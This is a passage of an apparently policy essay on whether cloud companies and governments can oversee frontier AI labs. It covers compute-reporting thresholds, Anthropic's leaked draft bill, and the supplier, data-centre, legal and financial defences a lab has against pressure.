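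The lab could avoid this by training for 45 days with one supplier and then moving the unfinished model to another, so that each supplier would see only half the run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and find a confidential way to compare records. They also argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the compute used for current models, a lab would need more than ten suppliers to keep each one's share below it.

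That argument works for the largest runs, but a lab can hide a run 50 per cent over the threshold by splitting it between just two suppliers. Using several suppliers isn't suspicious in itself, since Anthropic already rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

A lab that trains in its own data centre has no outside supplier to report it. Google, Meta and xAI could all do this. The paper proposes applying the same duties to in-house compute, and suggests protecting whistleblowers or sending inspectors.

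The scheme could also miss dangerous models even if it works as designed. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a training run below the threshold may eventually produce a model as capable as those that once required a run above it. A model can also be dangerous because its safeguards are weak, and records of chip use would not reveal a flaw like the one Amazon found in Claude Fable 5.

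Finally, the regulator needs the staff to investigate and the power to act. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found nothing in US law that explicitly allowed the government to make a cloud company stop a lab's training run because the model might be dangerous.

### What governments did with the idea

The US government has dropped most of the oversight it had started to set up through cloud companies. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers never became final.

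California came closest to making cloud companies check American labs. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would also have required labs to be able to shut down their own models. The AI bills Newsom has signed since don't include this "kill switch", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for the most powerful models on their developers.

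Washington has kept the enforcement role for some foreign customers. Under its November 2026 rule, data centre owners who rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies without a licence may lose access to American chips. Heim and colleagues had suggested using a similar threat to stop labs from escaping oversight by moving abroad. Under their proposal, the United States and its allies might sell advanced chips only to countries that supervised large training runs. The 2026 rule doesn't require anyone to check whether a model is safe.

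### Can an investor or competitor be a fair overseer?

A cloud company has a reason to hide a lab's violations if it owns part of the lab, and to exaggerate them if it competes with the lab. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, so it has both reasons. Heim and colleagues worried mainly about concealment, and wrote that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommended extra outside checks and perhaps limits on the partnerships.

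A cloud company has little room to distort a statement that a customer used 60,000 chips for 90 days, and a regulator can check it against electricity use or chip purchases. The company has much more room if it must decide whether a model seems dangerous enough to mention. The conflict of interest is therefore a strong objection to letting cloud companies choose what to report, but a weaker one to automatic reports of compute use.

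The cloud companies' own models are harder to oversee this way. If inspectors have to visit Google's data centres to check Google DeepMind, they could inspect every lab directly instead of relying on cloud companies. A cloud company's records would still help with labs that rent computing power, because a lab hiding a training run would need the cloud company to lie too. But Anthropic and OpenAI would then face a check that Google avoided, unless the inspections of Google were just as strict.

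### Punishing speech and discouraging openness

Heim and colleagues also encourage cloud companies to add AI safety rules to their terms of service and enforce those rules themselves. This is probably the riskiest part of the proposal, because a company that wants to please the government could cite a broadly worded safety rule when it drops a lab for criticising the president. As with Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks, outsiders might never learn whether the stated reason was the real one.

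For cases where a cloud company enforces regulations on the government's behalf, the paper calls for formal rules on when the company can refuse a developer compute, official channels between providers and regulators, and a way to appeal. These protections would make an improper order easier to challenge, but they would not help a lab whose supplier said it was acting on its own terms. Lawmakers would therefore also need to limit what a supplier can do without an order.

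Labs might respond to oversight by telling their partners less. A lab that saw what happened to Fable might give fewer companies early access to its next model. It could also forbid partners from testing the model's safeguards without permission. Fewer people would then look for flaws before attackers found them.

So far there is little sign of this. Anthropic still works with Amazon on judging jailbreaks, and it agreed to share more with officials after the June shutdown. But it agreed under the threat of new controls, so its agreement doesn't show what a lab would do if it were free to choose.

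A clear reporting duty might reduce the fear. If every partner had to report the same few things, a lab would gain nothing by looking for one that would report less. The law could require a partner to send the lab a copy of any report about a safeguard. It could also give the lab a few days to respond unless an attack was already under way.

### Rules to separate loosening from tightening

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on Claude, while the Commerce Department wanted tighter safeguards on Fable. A cloud company's power to cut off compute would serve either purpose, so a law creating that power would need to limit the reasons for using it.

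One possible rule would let officials delay or restrict a model but never penalise a lab for refusing to permit a particular use. It would have prohibited Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but allowed the June order and left the Pentagon free to buy a different model.

That rule would not be enough by itself. A government could block a lab's new model, cite a vague danger, and let the lab know it would lift the block if the lab dropped its limits on surveillance. To make this harder, the law could define the dangers in advance and require officials to give the lab their evidence in writing and apply the same test to competing models. The June order would have had trouble meeting the last two conditions.

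A tighter safeguard can also make people less safe if it hinders defenders, as Katie Moussouris warned about Fable. A regulator would have to take that harm into account, but couldn't measure it from a cloud company's records of chip use.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

A government could regulate the labs directly instead. In June 2026 Anthropic called for laws that would require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). The rules would apply to labs that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic (2026) added that the law might later need a threshold based on what models can do, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

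Anthropic then gave a draft bill to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

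Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk. A lab could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

Critics thought the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

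Hashim also considers the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's lets them certify themselves and doesn't let the department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and only Congress could then strengthen the rules in those areas. Hashim does prefer the draft's provisions on labs' security and on the risks of AI systems that do AI research.

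Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the court's role as a protection against abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him comparing it with emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He also said that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and that it wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

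Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. He notes that under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. A similar provision would answer much of his objection while still requiring a judge's approval before the government could act against a lab.

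Amazon's finding about Fable shows why the choice of standard matters. On the public evidence, the Commerce Department would have struggled to prove an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. The court's standard would have spared customers a needless shutdown if the outside experts were right about the flaw, but if officials were right, it could have kept Fable online until someone used the model in an attack.

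The draft might not have prevented the June order. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If a court accepted that reading, officials who expected to lose under the new law could send another export-control letter. To protect labs from arbitrary orders, a bill would need to say when officials may use those older powers against a model.

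### What inspectors could see that cloud companies can't

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed going further than the draft. His November outline for legislation would limit how quickly AI may be used to improve itself and would place evaluators inside each lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

An evaluator inside a lab could find out that a model had failed a safety test, which a cloud company's records would not show. Putting evaluators inside the lab would also work at Google or Meta, where there is no separate cloud company to report on the lab. But a lab could hide a project from its evaluators. If it rented the chips for that project, the cloud company's records might be the only outside evidence that the model existed.

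## What can a lab do to keep its safety decisions its own?

A lab can make itself harder to pressure by spreading its work across suppliers, running its own data centres, keeping plenty of cash and going to court. These measures work best against a cloud company acting alone or officials who lack the legal power to do what they want, but they do little against a lawful order to the lab itself.

| Defence | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost | How it has worked |
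|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Denial by one company | Software for several kinds of chip | Anthropic got a whole data centre within a month in 2026 |
| Own data centres | Denial through cloud companies | Long power and building contracts | Anthropic's first opened in 2026 |
| Long notice periods | Denial | The lab can't leave quickly either | SpaceX asked for a short term |
| Limits on disclosure | Information | Dangers may stay hidden | Would probably not have stopped the June shutdown |
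| Many customers, large reserves | Persuasion | Discounts for long contracts | Anthropic kept its limits after losing Pentagon work |
| Stock market listing | Persuasion by partners | Shareholders who dislike conflict | Too early to judge, since Anthropic listed in November 2026 |
| Court | Denial without legal authority | Time and reputation | One win and one loss for Anthropic |

### Losing a supplier on 90 days' notice

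Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Its software for dividing the work among them took years to build, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A lab without such software might need months before it could use spare chips of an unfamiliar kind.

Suppose a lab has 5 gigawatts of computing capacity and plans to have 9.5 a year later. Parekh (2026) reports these figures in *AI* for Anthropic in 2026 and 2027. Assume also that capacity grows steadily and that one supplier provides a fifth of the current capacity and would have provided a fifth of the growth. That supplier then gives 90 days' notice that it will stop supplying the lab.

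The lab's best hope is a finished data centre that its owner no longer needs. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 within the month. SpaceX could do this because xAI had already moved its training to another site.

New capacity takes much longer. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent 460 megawatts in West Virginia, but the first chips there should start running only in late 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery spread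 across 2027 and 2028.

No good public figure exists for how long a frontier lab needs to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips. The example assumes one month for chips the lab already uses and six months for a new kind. The real time could be longer, since OpenAI was apparently still moving to Microsoft's cloud after 17 months.

The table below gives the lab's capacity in gigawatts. It assumes the lab finds 0.3 gigawatts of spare capacity with familiar chips before the notice runs out, and nothing more in the first year. The last column shows the lab's capacity if suppliers of 70 per cent of its compute left at the same time.

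| Time since notice | Planned | One supplier leaves (20%) | Several leave (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of notice | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90 days | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| One year | 9.5 | 7.9 | 3.2 |

Losing one supplier would slow the lab down but not stop it. After 90 days the lab would have slightly more capacity than on the day of the notice, because its other suppliers would still be adding more. That would be about 15 per cent less than planned, but the lab could probably cope by delaying some research. New capacity ordered on the day of the notice would arrive nine to 15 months after the old supplier left.

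Software would matter more if the spare chips were of a new kind. The lab would need six months to adapt its software to them but would have only three months' notice, so the chips would be of little use for the first three months after the supplier left. With a new data centre, engineers could finish the software before the chips arrived.

Switching also costs money. In *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity and slower service. Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more from SpaceX, so the move would probably cost more now. With $131 billion on hand, the company could pay several times that amount, but it would have more trouble finding replacement chips.

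### Several suppliers under one government

A lab that has a price dispute with one supplier can usually find another, but a government can pressure all the suppliers at once. Hegseth's February ban would have applied to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

In the example, losing 70 per cent of its suppliers' capacity would leave the lab with about a third of the compute it had planned. It would need another 4 gigawatts, more than 13 times what Anthropic got at Colossus 1.

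A foreign supplier may still be exposed to US government pressure. Nscale, which will provide the capacity in West Virginia, is based in London, but the site is in the United States and will use Nvidia's chips. Having several suppliers still helps, because officials would have to persuade more companies, and if one refused, the lab might have enough compute to keep resisting.

The government can protect itself in the same way, and a lab that its customers can easily replace has less bargaining power. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune reported.

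### Data centres of its own

Anthropic hopes to depend less on its competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that other companies build and run for it. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build custom data centres with the developer Fluidstack, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). The first Anthropic Direct data centre opened in 2026. Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic's newer leases at $125.2 billion over five years.

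Anthropic owns very little of its computing infrastructure. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic also still relies on some of its cloud and chip partners because they provided money or credit for construction.

The programme does make the denial route harder. Amazon can stop renting its own machines to a lab, but it can't turn off machines in a building that another company runs. To cut those off, an official would have to approach the building's operator, the company leasing out the chips or the power supplier. These companies may be easier to frighten than Amazon, because a single federal contract or permit could matter much more to them.

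Dedicated data centres also need power and permits, which give governments other ways to interfere. Opposition to data centres has become an election issue in the United States, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. In the same discussion, Rolfes warned that a lab may contract for capacity that still lacks power or permits. If local officials delayed a permit for a year, the lab would have to keep renting from the cloud companies it wanted to leave.

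The bills could also make a lab less willing to delay a model. Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts last 20 years, and its leases on Broadcom's equipment last five. At some planned sites it will pay for the gas that generates the electricity, whatever the price. It has also publicly committed to cover any electricity price increases that its data centres cause for consumers. A lab with these costs needs steady revenue, so a long delay for safety testing becomes more expensive.

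### Longer notice and narrower clauses

A notice period of 12 to 18 months would roughly match the time a lab needs to get new capacity, but suppliers may not agree to it. Elon Musk described SpaceX's original agreement with Anthropic as a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice on either side. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to Gizmodo.

Long notice would also make it harder for the lab to leave. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). At that price, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion during a 90-day notice period and $15 billion during a year's notice.

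A supplier's right to act without notice could matter more. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. If it does, its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as harm. Musk could use the clause to stop a dangerous model, but he could also cite it to withdraw the compute for commercial or political reasons.

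A lab could ask its suppliers to agree that they will suspend service only under a written legal order and will tell the lab about any informal request from an official. It could also ask to stop its minimum payments during a suspension. These terms wouldn't protect the lab from a binding order, and the supplier might charge more for accepting them.

### What partners may tell the government

A lab can run its most sensitive projects in its own data centres, where cloud companies would learn less about them. It can also require partners to keep quiet about any flaw they find until the lab has fixed it.

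Neither step would have helped much with Fable, because anyone could test it. To help, a contract would have had to keep Amazon from calling officials until Anthropic fixed the flaw, and it still would not have stopped the other companies that called the government.

A waiting period can be dangerous. Suppose a cloud company finds that a lab's model will explain how to disable the controls of a water treatment plant, but its contract with the lab forbids it to tell anyone else for 60 days. If the lab wrongly thinks the flaw is minor, the plant's operators won't know they need to protect themselves.

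Industry-wide rules would be safer than leaving each lab to write its own secrecy clause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the scale for judging jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with its partners will include a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. The companies could add reporting deadlines to the scale. A partner might, for example, report the most serious flaws to the lab and the government on the same day, but give the lab 30 days to fix a minor one before telling the government. Companies would still disagree about borderline cases, and the government could still act on any report it received.

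### Customers, cash and shareholders

Cash protects a lab from partners who hint that they may invest less. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

Having many customers also helps, provided they don't all leave at once. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that commit them to a minimum amount of spending and can't be canceled. These contracts would keep some revenue coming in during a dispute with the government.

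But customers may want protection from the dispute too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra contract safeguards because of its conflict with the Pentagon. A bank might insist on the right to end its contract if the government restricted Claude, and Anthropic would then lose that revenue just when it needed it.

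Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and completed its stock market listing on 19 November. The listing gave it another way to raise money without relying on cloud partners, and its special share classes keep new shareholders from taking control. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives directors some legal protection if they turn down a profitable contract on safety grounds.

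Shareholders can still sell their shares when the government threatens the company. If an official threatened new export controls and the share price fell 15 per cent in a day, investors would press the company to settle, and employees who hold shares would lose money too. The official could create this pressure without involving a cloud company. But some investors may like a lab that stands up to the military. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a ban on military work could attract some buyers and put off others.

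### The political risks in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the consequences the company expects. The government might investigate Anthropic, enforce rules against it but not its competitors, or treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. Anthropic still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking publicly about AI policy.

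Companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out. Such a warning protects the company if investors later complain that it hid a risk, so it isn't a forecast. But Anthropic had already faced a Pentagon ban and an export control when it warned that government attitudes might hurt its customer ties.

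Most of these threats would affect the lab directly, not through a cloud partner. For example, if the government refused visas to a lab's researchers, having several suppliers and its own power station wouldn't help the lab.

### Going to court and acting together

A court can act before a 90-day notice period ends. A judge provisionally blocked Hegseth's ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, although another court left the narrower Pentagon designation in force. But suing isn't always the quickest way to get a restriction lifted. In June, Anthropic obeyed the export control, negotiated, and had Fable back online in 19 days.

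Lawsuits have other drawbacks. Anthropic warns that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it wins. Lawsuits also need evidence, and pressure applied in private rarely leaves any.

Other companies can share the burden of a lawsuit at little expense by filing supporting briefs, which can show a judge that a government measure hurts more than one lab. Competitors may want to help because they fear that the government will treat them the same way next, but they may also hope to win the contract that the lab has lost.

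Published safety commitments make it harder for a lab to give way quietly, because outsiders can see when it drops one. They offer more protection if several labs make the same promise, since the government can't simply buy from a more willing competitor. That protection was missing in February, when OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Labs would also have to coordinate carefully, because competition law may treat a joint refusal to sell to a customer as an illegal boycott. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid that problem.

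Competition also limits what a lab will promise to do alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

### Should a government be able to overrule a lab?

Voters can't remove a lab's directors as they can a president, even though the directors' decisions affect people who have never used the lab's products. A lab may also favour rules that suit it. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) points out that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker.

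The same defences would protect a lab that was wrong. Suppose officials have good evidence that a new model can help someone make a pathogen, and the lab refuses to withdraw it. A lab with its own data centres, enough cash to last for years and good lawyers could keep the model running longer while it argues. People who want labs to resist the Pentagon therefore have to accept some risk that labs will resist justified safety orders too.

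Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership, with the labs' computing operations separated from their work on new products. The government would manage the product work much like its national laboratories, and Congress could supervise it more rigorously than venture capitalists have.

Public ownership would make the labs more accountable to Congress, but it would remove a company that can refuse the government's demands. If Claude had belonged to a federal agency in February 2026, the president could have told the agency to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and perhaps nobody would have had both the will and the legal standing to sue.

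The democratic argument is strongest when a legislature has passed a law that says what officials may do and lets a court review it. It is much weaker when an official threatens a lab's suppliers without such a law. Hegseth's ban went beyond any power Congress had given him, so Anthropic wasn't defying voters' elected representatives by resisting it. If Congress passed a law against Anthropic's limits, the company would have to obey, even if it owned every chip it used.
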